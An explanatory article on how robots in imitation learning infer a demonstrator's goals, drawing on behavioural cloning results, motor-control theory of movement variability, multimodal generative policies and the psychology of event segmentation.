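# Inferring goals and intentions from observed actions in imitation learning

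## Copying movements and copying goals

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a robot or a program learns a task from recorded demonstrations. Often the learner can't replay the recording, because the objects are in different places or because it has a gripper where the demonstrator had a hand. It then helps to know what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. Working this out from the demonstrator's actions is called goal inference. Psychologists study the same problem in children and apes, and some of the vocabulary comes from their work.

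*Motion Reasoning for Goal-Based Imitation Learning* (Huang, Chao and colleagues, 2019) describes an ordinary kitchen scene where the difficulty arises. A person moves a cracker box into a storage area and then puts a bowl on the stove. Putting the box away may have been part of the job (the tidying reading), or the box may have stood between the bowl and the stove and the person moved it only to get past (the clearing reading).

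Suppose a robot is in a kitchen where the cracker box sits well away from the stove. Under the tidying reading, the robot moves the bowl and carries the box to storage, while under the clearing reading it leaves the box alone. If a sugar box blocks the way instead, the robot should move the sugar box and ignore the crackers under the clearing reading, but still put the crackers in storage under the tidying reading. The demonstration's final scene and list of actions fit both readings, so neither shows which one is right. Huang and colleagues tried to tell the readings apart by the path the box took.

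### States, policies, rewards and goals

A *state* describes the scene at one moment, including where the box, the bowl and the hand are. An *action* is what the agent does next, such as closing the hand or moving it slightly left. A *trajectory* is the time-ordered record of states in one performance, along with the actions if they were recorded. A film of the kitchen records only states, but someone who guides a robot's arm by hand can record both, because the robot logs its joint angles and the forces at its joints.

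A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, written $\pi(a \mid s)$. With the bowl in hand and a free path, a sensible policy puts nearly all its probability on moving towards the stove. A *reward function* $r(s,a)$ gives a numerical score to states or actions, and we assume the agent acts to maximise its total reward over time. In the kitchen, the reward function might add a point for a bowl on the stove and subtract a little for effort and a lot for spilling.

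A *Markov decision process* puts these pieces together. Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Observation*, write it as $(S, A, T, r, \gamma, \rho_0)$. $S$ and $A$ are the possible states and actions, $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $\rho_0$ gives the probabilities of the starting states. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total,

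$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. For example, what happens when someone pushes the box doesn't depend on how it came to be in the way. Imitation learning keeps all of this except $r$, which it replaces with demonstrations.

A *goal* is the state of the world, or a condition on it, that an agent acts to bring about, such as the bowl being on the stove. A *subgoal* is a condition to be met along the way, such as a clear path to the stove. If the person moved the box only to clear the path, the box being in storage is a by-product of where they put it down, not a goal or subgoal. An *intention* is the goal an agent is acting on at a given moment, together with the plan it has adopted. While carrying the box, the person intends to clear the path by setting the box down in storage, although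 the final goal concerns only the bowl. Many machine-learning papers use "intention" for the goal alone.

A goal can also serve a further goal. If the bowl later goes back to the table so that someone can eat from it, then having it on the stove was only a way to heat the food.

A *skill* is a reusable piece of behaviour with its own policy and its own stopping condition. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, introduced the term "option" for such a policy, which is followed over a period of time. For example, the skill "put the held object on the burner" can start whenever the hand holds something, stops when the object rests on the burner, and works for either a pan or a bowl. Since one skill can serve many goals, recognising the skill isn't enough to identify the goal.

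### Behavioural cloning

The simplest way to learn from a demonstration skips the goal altogether. Behavioural cloning treats the recording as a pile of worked examples, in which the observation is the question and the demonstrator's action is the right answer. This is ordinary supervised learning, the same procedure that trains a program to label photographs. Training adjusts the policy to minimise

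$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \text{demonstrations}}\big[-\log \pi(a \mid s)\big],$$

which is large whenever the policy gives a low probability to what the demonstrator actually did. The result is a map from observations to actions. The reasons for the actions appear nowhere in the formula, and a movement that served the task counts exactly as much as one that got a cracker box out of the way.

Large-scale robot control still relies mainly on behavioural cloning and imitation learning, as Park and Levine (2026) point out in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) count vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands, among the systems that learn a direct mapping from sensor input to output.

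*A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes an early autopilot built from the logs of three people who each flew a simulated aircraft thirty times, about 90,000 recorded events in all. A decision-tree program turned the logs into rules. Under one take-off rule, once the plane is moving, the autopilot pulls back hard on the stick until the elevation reading passes 4, then levels the stick. Because of a built-in reaction delay, the reading usually ends up near 11, about where the human pilot had it. The rule works, but it contains nothing about the pilot's goal of reaching 2,000 feet. Bain and Sammut remark that such controllers have "no representation of goals" and can fail entirely in a situation outside the training data.

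This approach still relied on goals, though. The researchers had divided the flight into seven stages beforehand, and hand-written code decided when to move from one stage to the next. In *Goal-Directed Learning to Fly*, Isaac and Sammut later had the program learn the goal settings separately from the control skill that achieves them, and could then reuse the learnt manoeuvres on a flight path that included new ones.

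Cloning works well in a kitchen that resembles the recorded ones because an action and the reason for it nearly always occur together there, so a learner that copies the action benefits from the reason without having to infer it. Park and Levine offer suggestive evidence. They trained policies on simulated manipulation tasks, using scripted motions that mimic human ones, and success generally held steady or kept rising long after the policies had begun to overfit, that is, to fit their training examples at the expense of predicting new ones. One of their hypotheses is that an overfitted policy stays close to the nearest recorded motion, which is often reasonable even when the objects have moved somewhat. This is plausible, but they leave the measurements that would test it to later work.

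Cloning fails in two different ways. One is drift. Burnwal and colleagues describe how a small error takes the learner to a state no demonstrator visited, where it has no examples to follow and so makes a larger error. Drift has little to do with understanding the goal, since a learner that knew exactly what the bowl was for could still fumble it.

The other failure is to carry out the wrong task competently. Much of the evidence comes from LIBERO, a standard set of simulated manipulation tasks. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reported that policies with over 90% success on the standard version fell to 0% under changes to the objects, starting positions, instructions and surroundings. The policies still made grasping movements when an irrelevant item had replaced the target. Policies can handle some other changes. *ΔWAM* (2026) reached 87.8% across shifts in camera position, lighting, background, wording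 and other conditions, against 98.2% in the original setting, but most of those shifts leave the task itself unchanged. When *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) changed the named target to another object in the same scene, the policies still carried out the original task.

Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, studied what a policy does when it fails like this. They ran 381 trials of a policy called π0.5 with altered requests or scenes. In 69% of them the robot followed a familiar behaviour: the original task, another task from the demonstrations, or a hybrid. In 27% it did what the change required or came close, and in the remaining 4% its movements were incoherent. The policy did respond to what it saw. In nine trials the researchers swapped two objects and also nudged them, and every time the arm adjusted smoothly to the nudge but went for the wrong object, which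 was now in the old target's place.

They attribute this to the training demonstrations, which pair each instruction with only a narrow family of movements. A policy that finds the named object and moves it then fits the demonstrations no better than one that runs a fixed routine whenever it gets a certain sentence. More recordings of the same kind don't distinguish the two policies, but showing the same instruction in visibly different layouts that call for different actions does. Chen and colleagues collected such demonstrations for a real robot arm and trained on them in matched pairs. With the same number of demonstrations (400), success at unseen positions rose from 3 of 40 attempts to 35 of 40.

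I'd be wrong, then, to put all the blame on cloning as such.

A cloned policy stores no goal, but it can behave as though it tracked one if that is the easiest way to fit the demonstrations. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) likewise attributes imitation failures to data coverage, training choices and shifts at deployment rather than to supervised learning itself.

### Movement, result, intention

Carpenter and Call (2007), in *The question of 'what to imitate'*, illustrate the problem for roboticists with an actor who pushes a lever with his foot. A robot told to imitate him should perhaps use its foot too. If the actor's arms were broken, his movement and its effect on the lever would be the same, but a robot with working hands might do better to use them, because the actor's reason for using his foot doesn't apply to it.

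An imitator can therefore copy the movement, the result or the intention. In the kitchen example, copying the movement means tracing the same arcs with the arm. Copying the result means leaving the box in storage and the bowl on the stove, by whatever movements. If the demonstrator moved the box only to clear the way, copying the intention means getting the bowl onto the stove and touching the box only if it is in the way.

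Psychologists distinguish *imitation* from *emulation*, but they don't all define the terms the same way. *Evidence for Emulation in Chimpanzees in Social Settings* (Tennie, Call and Tomasello, 2010) defines imitation as copying the demonstrator's bodily actions and emulation as reproducing the change in the environment. *A computational model of social-learning mechanisms* (Lopes, Melo and colleagues) includes the goal in its definition of imitation. The imitator copies the movements and results it believes the demonstrator intended, so a person repeating a sentence leaves out the speaker's cough. Machine-learning researchers use "imitation learning" for all of these, including emulation.

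Tennie and colleagues tested whether chimpanzees copy movements, using a peanut at the bottom of an upright tube. A chimpanzee can get the peanut by spitting water into the tube until it floats up, but only 7 of 44 animals in an earlier study had discovered this. Chimpanzees that had not solved the problem watched either another chimpanzee spit water into the tube or a human pour water in from a bottle. Both demonstrations increased successful spitting equally, even though the animals that saw the bottle had to think of spitting themselves. Seeing the action gave no detectable advantage, which suggests emulation. The experiment can't distinguish copying the result from copying the goal, because each demonstration gave information about both.

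Researchers disagree about whether emulation requires any grasp of the goal. *The direct perception hypothesis* describes the original proposal, that observing the result is enough, and the evidence against it. That evidence includes toddlers completing an action they have only seen fail, with no successful result to copy.

Lopes and colleagues turn the distinction into arithmetic. Their simulated observer scores each possible action by

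$$Q_{out} = \lambda_B Q_B + \lambda_E Q_E + \lambda_I Q_I,$$

where $Q_B$ reflects the observer's own preferences (chiefly for less effort), $Q_E$ the chance of reaching the observed end state, and $Q_I$ the fit with the inferred intention. The three weights add up to one. Applied to the lever, $Q_E$ is the same for hand and foot if both work equally well. $Q_I$ favours the foot when the actor could have used a hand and didn't, and is indifferent when his arms were broken. A learner with a large $\lambda_E$ emulates, and one with a large $\lambda_I$ imitates in Lopes and colleagues' sense.

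### What an inference can produce

A learner that tries to copy the demonstrator's goal must represent that goal in some form, and the form determines what the learner can do next.

The simplest way to represent a goal is to name it. Huang and colleagues write it as a list of conditions that must become true, such as `on_stove(bowl)`. A planner can use that list to work out movements for a different arm in another kitchen with different obstacles. However, the conditions must come from a set fixed in advance, and the demonstration and the robot must share the same planning vocabulary. A condition like `on_stove(bowl)` also does not specify that the bowl's contents shouldn't spill.

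A reward function can account for the spilling. It assigns a value to every outcome, so a learner can trade speed against care, or choose the least bad option when the goal is out of reach. *Inverse reinforcement learning* recovers such a function from behaviour. Burnwal and colleagues call the problem ill-defined, because many reward functions explain the same behaviour. Even with a reward function, the learner still has to find a policy that earns the reward.

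With a sequence of subgoals (path clear, bowl in hand, bowl on stove), the learner can split a long task into steps, see which step failed and resume from there. The wording of the subgoals matters a lot. In a kitchen with no obstacle, "path clear" is already true, so the learner moves on, but "box in storage" sends it looking for a box.

A program adds conditions and repetition, such as "while anything blocks the path, move it aside; then put the bowl on the stove." The same program works whether the kitchen has no obstacles or three, and a person can read and correct it before the robot moves.

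Finally, the purpose may exist only as an internal vector, a list of numbers inside a trained policy that influences which task the policy carries out. Chen and colleagues found something like this in π0.5. They examined 45 trials where the robot had switched to another demonstrated task, comparing its internal state with the states produced by ten candidate instructions. In 34 trials, the closest match was the task the robot actually carried out. They also overwrote the internal state with one from a different task. The arm then ended nearer to that other task's object in 109 of 200 trials, compared with none of 200 in the controls. Researchers can use such a vector to predict or redirect what a policy does without retraining it, though only crudely. The vector reflects the task the policy has selected, which may not be the one the demonstrator or user had in mind, and the arm did not complete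 the substituted task in any of the 200 trials.

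## Why one goal appears as many different movements

A person who puts the same bowl on the same burner twenty times makes twenty different movements. This variation is a problem for a learner that copies movements, but it helps a learner that infers goals, because the few things that hardly differ across the recordings are often the things the person was trying to get right.

### Where the variation comes from

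The body has more joints than most tasks need. In *Choosing Actions* (2013), Rosenbaum, Chapman and colleagues use eight numbers to describe the task of pressing an elevator button. Six give the button's position and orientation, and the other two give its width and the force needed to press it. The arm, fingers and spine together have far more than eight *degrees of freedom*, or independent ways to move. A person can therefore press the button in infinitely many postures and reach each posture by infinitely many paths. The physiologist Nikolai Bernstein was the first to recognise this redundancy as a problem for theories of movement.

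Bernstein reported that a blacksmith's hammer follows a more repeatable path than the blacksmith's body does. Martin, Reimann and Schöner (2019) point out in *A process account of the uncontrolled manifold structure of joint space variance* that the report had flaws, including a direct comparison between the spread of a position and the spread of a posture. Later researchers worked entirely with joint angles and asked which combinations move the hand and which leave it in place. They found that the joints vary more from one repetition to the next along the combinations that leave the hand in place. This result has held up across many tasks and age groups.

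Starting positions differ too. Martin and colleagues marked the starting posture of the arm and asked three participants to return to it as closely as they could, but the postures still varied enough that the researchers had to add the variation to their simulation separately. Latash (2012), in *Movements that are Both Variable and Optimal*, suggests that people may be minimising the same cost each time from slightly different starting states, although the cost itself may also change. Obstacles have a larger effect. A jar in front of the burner forces a detour, and someone holding a baby may press the elevator button with an elbow.

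Bodies and habits add differences in movement that are unrelated to the task. A short person lifting something onto a high shelf has to stretch further than a tall one, and may hold it lower down to compensate. A robot with a gripper differs even more from a human demonstrator. Cohen and Rosenbaum saw the effect of habit when they had people move a toilet plunger from one shelf to another and back. On the way back, people gripped it close to where they had just held it, although a fresh plan would have put the hand elsewhere.

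Seegelke (2015), in *Observing end-state comfort favorable actions does not modulate action plan recall*, tested whether watching someone else move a plunger changes where people grip it on the return trip. Twenty-four participants took turns with an assistant who always gripped the plunger at one height, chosen to make the participant's return trip comfortable. The participants didn't copy that height. They still lowered their grip by about 1 cm for every 10 cm increase in shelf height, much as they did when they made both trips themselves. Their adjustments also had almost no correlation with the assistant's, but that is weak evidence against copying, since the assistant hardly adjusted.

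Finally, noise makes nerve signals and muscle forces fluctuate, so even the same person with the same plan and posture would not repeat a movement exactly.

### Correcting only what matters

Noise pushes a movement off course in every direction. In *optimal feedback control*, a theory of coordination that Todorov and Jordan proposed in 2002, the controller uses the current state to choose the best command for the task. On an older view, the brain instead picks one desired path and corrects every departure from it.

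Todorov and Jordan show in *A Minimal Intervention Principle for Coordinated Movement* that an optimal feedback controller corrects a deviation only when it interferes with the task. Correcting a harmless deviation would take effort and add noise, because motor noise grows with the size of the command, without improving performance on the task.

To make "harmless" precise, let $v^*(x,t)$ be the cost an agent can expect from state $x$ at time $t$ until the end of the movement, if it acts optimally from then on. If the average movement passes through $\bar{x}$ and this one is off by $\delta$, the deviation changes the expected cost by

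$$\Delta v^* = v^*(\bar{x}+\delta,\,t) - v^*(\bar{x},\,t).$$

A deviation is redundant when $\Delta v^* = 0$. Todorov and Jordan show that, to a close approximation, the optimal controller for a broad class of systems leaves redundant deviations uncorrected and resists those that raise the cost.

In one of Todorov and Jordan's simulations, two points start 20 cm apart and must stop at the same place, wherever that is. If both drift 2 cm to the right, the gap between them stays the same and nothing needs correcting. If only one drifts, the correction that takes the least effort is for each point to make up about half of the change in the gap. Over many runs, the points always stop close together, but where they meet varies a lot. In another simulation, a point has to pass through two intermediate targets before stopping at a third. Its paths vary more between the targets than at them, and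 making one target smaller reduces the variation there. Todorov and Jordan report that people tracing a path through such targets closely matched this prediction.

### What stays constant

An observer can run this reasoning backwards. Take one direction of movement, and let $x_t$ be the deviation from the average at step $t$. At each step the controller removes a fraction $k$ of the deviation, and noise adds a random amount $\varepsilon_t$ with variance $\sigma^2$:

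$$x_{t+1} = (1-k)\,x_t + \varepsilon_t.$$

The variance settles where the corrections balance the noise, at

$$V = \frac{\sigma^2}{1-(1-k)^2}.$$

If an agent corrects a fraction $k$ of its deviation at each step, and each step adds noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the deviation settles at about $1.3\,\sigma^2$ for $k = 0.5$ and $5.3\,\sigma^2$ for $k = 0.1$. Without correction, it grows at every step. If noise is similar in all directions, a small spread indicates strong correction, and an efficient agent corrects strongly only where errors interfere with the task. Features that stay constant across demonstrations are therefore evidence about the goal. In 100 randomly generated control problems, Todorov and Jordan found that the spread tended to be smaller in directions with a higher task cost.

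Suppose the bowl's final position varies by 1 cm across the twenty demonstrations, while the height of the person's elbow varies by 15 cm. The goal then probably concerns the bowl and not the elbow. If the bowl also stays level all the way to the stove, the person probably cared about not spilling.

A feature can stay constant across demonstrations without being part of the goal. The simplest reason is that the scene never changed. If the bowl always goes on a stove that stands in the same corner, it always ends up the same distance from the window, and the recordings can't show whether the window matters. Practice can also make movements more uniform. *Practice reduces task relevant variance modulation and forms nominal trajectory* (Osu, Morishige and colleagues, 2015) reports that as people learned to reach through several targets, their paths became stereotyped and varied less even where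 the task did not require it. This complicates imitation learning because researchers often prefer skilled demonstrators. Other regularities come from the human body, such as the tendency of hand paths between two points to be nearly straight, whatever the hand is reaching for.

People do not strictly follow the minimal intervention principle. *Implicit motor adaptation patterns in a redundant motor task manipulating a stick* describes earlier experiments in which researchers bent the path of a cursor mid-reach. People adjusted their hand movements even though the cursor still reached the target. Rácz and Valero-Cuevas (2013) came to a similar conclusion from a static three-finger grip in *Spatio-temporal analysis reveals active control of both task-relevant and task-irrelevant variables*. The pattern that the principle predicts may also not require feedback. *Stochastic optimal open-loop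 control as a theory of force and impedance planning* reproduces it in a simulated arm that stiffens its muscles in advance. This is a problem for the theory of feedback, but less of a problem for goal inference, because the arm still has to be stiffer in the directions that matter to the task.

Most of these complications make irrelevant features look constant, and far fewer make a relevant feature vary widely while the task still succeeds. Variation is therefore stronger evidence that a feature isn't part of the goal than constancy is that it is. If a bowl ends up facing a different way each time, that is good evidence that its orientation doesn't matter, but if it always faces north, the reason could be a goal, a habit or the position of the cupboard.

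### What a grip reveals about the next step

Some variation is informative in a single demonstration. Rosenbaum once watched a waiter fill glasses that stood upside down on a table. The waiter grasped each glass awkwardly, with his thumb pointing down, and turned it over so that his thumb pointed up while he poured. People often accept an uncomfortable grip at the start to finish in a comfortable one, a tendency called the *end-state comfort effect*.

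Seegelke, Hughes and Schack (2014), in *Manual (a)symmetries in grasp posture planning*, describe the first laboratory test. Twelve people picked up a horizontal bar and stood it on one end. Using the right hand, they took the bar overhand to stand it on its right end and underhand to stand it on its left. Both grips ended with the thumb up. Before the bar moved, an observer could tell from the grip which end would go down. In a later experiment, reported in *Corrections in Grasp Posture in Response to Modifications of Action Goals*, the initial grip led to a comfortable finish in 98% of undisturbed trials. If both placements are equally likely beforehand, an observer who predicts the placement by assuming a comfortable finish will be right about 98 times in 100.

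This cue is weaker in some tasks and in young children. Comfort may matter mainly because a comfortable posture gives better control. When a bolt stopped a rotating disk at the right place, so that the final position took little control, only half of Rosenbaum and colleagues' participants showed the end-state comfort effect. Seegelke and colleagues report a study in which participants moved a cylinder between disks. Half adopted the comfortable posture wherever the task demanded most precision, at the start or at the end, while the other half nearly always finished comfortably. In the bar task of *The End-State Comfort Effect in 3- to 8-Year-Old Children*, 13% of three-year-olds used the awkward grip when it would lead to a comfortable finish, compared with 94% of eight-year-olds. A robot that infers plans from grips needs information about who is gripping the object and how precisely it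 must be placed.

### One movement, several goals

The same movement can also serve different goals. Somebody who raises a hand in the street may be hailing a taxi or swatting at a wasp. In *Decoding intentions from movement kinematics*, Cavallo, Koul and colleagues (2016) tested how well movement alone reveals intention. They recorded 17 people reaching for a bottle, either to drink from it or to pour from it, and measured 16 features of the reach and grasp, such as the height of the wrist. A statistical classifier assigned 92.3% of the movements to the right intention.

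Human observers did much worse. Shown videos that stopped when the fingers touched the bottle, they could not reliably beat chance across a set of 256 movements. They did better, at 68% correct, on 100 movements that Cavallo and colleagues had picked for showing the telltale features most clearly. *Adults Do Not Distinguish Action Intentions Based on Movement Kinematics* found that adults failed to tell intentions apart in more natural scenes.

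The classifier that got 92.3% right had only two intentions to choose between, and it used measurements from reflective markers on the hand. In *Context shapes action understanding in social interactions*, a classifier choosing among three possible actions in a competitive game got 47.6% right, against 33.3% by chance. A robot watching through an ordinary camera in a kitchen has many more than three goals to consider. It will usually need to look at the surroundings (is there an empty glass next to the bottle?) or wait to see what the person does next.

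### Averaging two good routes

Variation can break behavioural cloning outright. Suppose a robot must get past a pillar. Half the demonstrations pass 30 cm to the left of its centre and half pass 30 cm to the right, from the same starting point. Write the sideways position as $a$, with left negative. A policy that outputs a single number and trains on squared error minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a+30)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(a-30)^2 = a^2 + 900.$$

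The error is smallest at $a = 0$, so the robot drives into the pillar. Either demonstrated route has an error of 1,800, twice the error at 0. More demonstrations don't help, because the average action is still 0. Predicting a single bell curve instead of a single number doesn't help either, because the curve also peaks at 0.

Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced this failure in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*. On four simulated navigation tasks with between 2 and 16 valid routes, a policy of this kind averaged the routes into an invalid path and never succeeded. It also scored 0% on a real surgical robot that could grasp a piece of tissue in either of two ways.

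One remedy is a *mixture* policy, which outputs several bell curves and a probability for each:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_k w_k\, \mathcal{N}(a;\, \mu_k, \sigma_k^2).$$

Here the model would learn two curves, centred at −30 and +30, each with probability one half. The robot picks a curve at random and then an action from it. The designer has to choose the number of curves in advance.

*Diffusion* policies avoid that choice. They start from random noise and remove it in learned steps until an action, or a short sequence of actions, remains (*Steering Generative Reinforcement Learning into Stable Robotic Controller*, 2026). Different noise can lead to different routes. *Flow-matching* policies instead move the noise continuously along a learned field of velocities. To train one, *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) mixes a demonstrated action $a$ with a random number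 $z$ as $I_t = ta + (1-t)z$, for a random time $t$ between 0 and 1. The network learns to predict the velocity $a - z$ from $I_t$, $t$ and the observation.

This method also uses squared error, but it doesn't steer into the pillar because the network averages over examples with similar mixtures at the same $t$. Suppose the noise has a spread of about 1 cm. Halfway through, at $t = 0.5$, the mixtures from right-hand demonstrations lie near +15 and those from left-hand ones near −15. At +15 almost every example is heading right, so the average velocity points right. When the policy runs, a starting number above zero ends up near +30 and one below zero near −30.

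The switch at zero has to be sharp. A network that changes too smoothly maps some starting numbers to the gap between the routes, where the pillar is. Datres and colleagues proved a limit on how many well-separated routes a smooth policy can cover. They also saw the effect on their two tasks with 16 routes, where generative policies found nearly all the routes but succeeded in only 37% to 52% of attempts.

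Diffusion and flow matching are now common in large robot policies. *Beyond Noise Steering* (2026) cites π0, a vision-language-action model that generates movements by flow matching, as an example. But the ability to represent several routes is probably not why these policies work well. Pan and colleagues compared flow matching with plain regression on 28 benchmarks, using the same network designs, and found that flow was clearly better on only a handful of high-precision tasks. In Push-T, where a robot pushes a T-shaped block and can go round either side, the flow policy sampled only one side even from a symmetric position. Averaging 64 of its proposed actions lowered success only from 0.97 to 0.95. Pan and colleagues credit flow's advantage to computing the action in several supervised steps, with noise added during training.

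Datres and colleagues help explain this by estimating how many distinct alternatives the demonstrations contain for similar observations. They found close to 1 for LIBERO and Push-T, and about 2.3 for the tissue task over longer stretches of movement. The pillar problem therefore exists but rarely arises in standard benchmarks. Whether it arises in large collections of real robot data is still an open question. Even where there are two good routes, learning one may be enough. A policy that had settled on a single way of grasping the tissue still succeeded 85% of the time.

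None of these policies represents what the routes are for. If everyone in the pillar demonstrations was walking to the same door and went round whichever side they liked, the robot can choose a side at random. But if those who went left were going to the sink and those who went right were going to the stove, a random choice takes the robot to the wrong place half the time. When nothing in the observation indicates the destination, the recordings show the same actions at the pillar in both cases, so even a perfect generative policy learns the same two peaks from each.

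Labelling the routes only partly helps. *MOSS* (2026) ties separate regions of the starting noise to recognisable kinds of behaviour, so that a user can select one. A user could then choose "left", but that wouldn't specify the destination. To tell whether two routes serve the same goal, a learner has to look further along the recordings and see whether they meet again at the door.

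## How people divide observed activity into steps

A learner that looks further along a recording needs to know where one step ends and the next begins, but the recording rarely shows this clearly. A person at a stove puts down a bowl, turns a knob and reaches for a spoon without fully stopping. People who watch the scene still see separate steps, and they largely agree on where to divide them. Psychologists call this division *event segmentation* and each dividing point a *boundary*.

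### Pressing a button

Researchers usually find the boundaries between steps by asking people to mark them. In 1973 the psychologist Darren Newtson had viewers watch a film and press a button whenever, in their judgement, one meaningful action ended and a different one began. His instructions in Newtson (1977), *Task and Observer Skill Factors in Accuracy of Assessment of Performance*, give the example of a man lighting a cigarette, where a viewer might press the button when the man stops lighting it and starts to put the matches away. Newtson told viewers there were no right or wrong answers, but people who divided the same seven-minute film again five weeks later did it in much the same way.

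How finely people divide a film depends partly on the viewer. In one of Newtson's experiments, men watched somebody try to build a tinkertoy tower within a time limit. Those who stood to win two dollars if he finished in time marked about 12 actions, while those with 25 cents or nothing at stake marked 20 to 22. Researchers therefore often tell viewers how finely to divide a film. Jeffrey Zacks and colleagues, who have done much of the later work, ask viewers to mark either the smallest meaningful units (*fine* segmentation) or the largest (*coarse*).

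To score agreement, researchers cut the film into one-second bins and work out what share of viewers pressed in each bin. They then correlate each viewer's presses with those shares. A viewer who presses very rarely or very often can't reach a high correlation, however well chosen the moments are, so researchers rescale the result to run from 0 to 1, as *PTSD is associated with impaired event processing and memory for everyday events* explains. If $r$ is the viewer's correlation, and $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest possible with that number of presses, then

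$$\text{agreement} = \frac{r - r_{\min}}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}.$$

For a fixed number of presses, $r$ increases linearly with the sum of the group's shares in the chosen bins, so the score is easy to work out by hand. Suppose a viewer presses twice, once in a second that 80% of the group marked and once in a second that 10% marked, for a sum of 0.9. If the two most popular seconds in the film had shares of 80% and 70%, the highest possible sum is 1.5. The lowest is 0, from two seconds that nobody marked, so the viewer scores 0.9/1.5 = 0.6.

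*Dynamic data visualizations as events* (2025) reports average agreement scores of 0.64 and 0.61 for two groups of viewers who pressed a button to divide animated maps into steps. The researchers shuffled the timing of the presses 10,000 times, scored the shuffled versions, and found that the viewers agreed more than they would have by chance.

### Small steps inside large ones

Mura, Petersen and colleagues (2013), in *IBES*, showed 12 people a 72-second video of someone fitting a memory module into a notebook computer. Viewers marked an average of 4.6 coarse steps and 12.0 fine ones, with individual counts ranging from 3 to 6 coarse steps and from 5 to 19 fine ones. The coarse boundaries fell into five clusters, all of which also appeared among the fine boundaries. In a second video, of a pump assembly, some viewers marked putting down the spanner as a separate fine step. When marking coarse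 steps, most of them counted it as part of tightening the screws.

This is the pattern to expect if people see small steps as parts of larger ones. But some overlap would occur by chance. If fine boundaries fall about every six seconds, a randomly timed press lands about 1.5 seconds from the nearest one on average. Mura and colleagues compared the clusters on a graph without correcting for this. Su and Swallow (2024), in *People can reliably detect action changes and goal changes during naturalistic perception*, describe a stricter test that Zacks and Barbara Tversky used. It compares the distance from each coarse boundary to the nearest fine one with the distance for random presses. They also cite studies going back to 1977 in which fine events nest inside coarse ones.

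Mura and colleagues also asked 20 other people to write an instruction manual from the notebook video. The manuals averaged 6.6 steps, between the coarse and fine counts. A typical one told the reader to turn the notebook over, undo two screws, take off the cover, insert the memory, and put everything back. Nobody included putting down a tool. People teaching a task apparently leave out some boundaries that they would mark as viewers, which matters to anyone who plans to use button presses as a robot's list of steps.

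### Boundaries without a button

In *Development of Event Segmentation in Language and Cognition*, Tınaz and Ünal (2026) suggest that people may divide an activity only because someone has asked them to. They also suspect that viewers consult their language when they decide what counts as a new event. French typically uses a separate verb phrase for each change of direction, while German can describe several changes in one phrase. In an earlier experiment, French speakers were more likely than German speakers to mark a boundary where a moving object changed direction.

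A less explicit method has viewers click through still frames from the film at their own pace. The time they spend on each frame indicates how much attention they give it. Hard, Recchia and Tversky introduced this method in *The shape of action* (2011) and found that viewers spent longer on frames they later marked as boundaries. Tınaz and Ünal tried it with speakers of Turkish, which resembles French in this respect. Adults used more phrases to describe a path that turned than one that didn't, but their attention followed a similar pattern for both. Language may therefore affect where people mark boundaries more than how they pay attention.

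Yuen, Lee and Papafragou (2026), in *Dwell Times Reveal Effects of Abstract Event Type on Attention Allocation*, used the slideshow to compare actions that have a natural completion, such as folding a handkerchief, with actions that merely stop, such as waving one. Viewers spent about 50 milliseconds longer on the last frames than on the middle ones when the action had a completion, and about 20 milliseconds longer when it didn't. They seem to give extra attention to an action that is about to achieve its result.

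Infants look longer at things that interest them, so researchers can use looking time to study how they divide up action. Baldwin, Baird and colleagues (2001), in *Infants Parse Dynamic Action*, showed 10- and 11-month-olds videos of continuous everyday action until the videos were familiar. They then showed versions in which the motion froze for a moment. Infants looked with renewed interest when the pause interrupted an intentional action, but not when it came just as the actor completed one. A second study ruled out the possibility that the interrupted versions were simply more eye-catching. Each study tested only 16 infants.

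The infants may have learned only which movements usually follow which, without knowing what the actor was trying to do. *Finding events in a continuous world* (Levine, Buchsbaum and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment that Baldwin's group later ran with adults to isolate this kind of learning. The researchers took 12 actions, such as pouring from a bottle or clinking it against a glass, and grouped them at random into four sets of three. The three actions in a set always appeared in the same order, so the first predicted the next two perfectly, but the next set could be predicted with a probability of only about one in three. Although no goal connected the actions, the adults could afterwards tell the original sets from sequences that spanned two sets.

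Roseberry, Richie and colleagues (2011) found in *Babies Catch a Break* that infants can learn which actions usually follow which by 7 to 9 months, younger than the infants who noticed the badly placed pauses. An infant could therefore begin by using these patterns to divide action into steps, and learn about goals later. Baldwin and colleagues describe the skill they found as a likely prerequisite for understanding intentions, and don't claim that the infants already understood them.

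### Predict, compare, update

The leading explanation of how people divide activity into steps is *event segmentation theory*, developed by Zacks and colleagues. According to the theory, a viewer keeps a working model of the current event that combines what is in view with general knowledge of how such events go. The viewer uses the model to predict the next few moments and keeps it as long as the predictions are roughly accurate. When the prediction error exceeds some threshold, the viewer pays closer attention to the scene and replaces the model, experiencing the replacement as a boundary between events.

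While a person carries a bowl to the stove, the bowl's path over the next second is easy to predict. Once the bowl is on the burner, the person might light the gas, fetch a lid or walk off to answer the door. A model of bowl-carrying doesn't help predict which, so a boundary between steps should fall at about the time the bowl comes to rest.

Zacks and colleagues tested the link to prediction in 2011 by pausing films of everyday activity and asking viewers what would happen five seconds later. Viewers did worse when a boundary lay between the pause and the moment they had to predict. This fits the theory that failed predictions cause boundaries but doesn't establish it, because the start of a new activity would be hard to predict even if people detected it in some other way.

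### Error or uncertainty

A viewer can also notice that a prediction is uncertain before it fails, so some researchers have proposed that people update their model when *prediction uncertainty* rises, without waiting for a *prediction error*. Uncertainty and error usually rise together, because people who don't know what comes next tend to guess wrong, but either can be high while the other is low. Someone who has watched a child go down a slide twice may confidently expect a third turn and be wrong when the child runs to the swings. Someone who has no idea what a cook will do next may happen to guess correctly.

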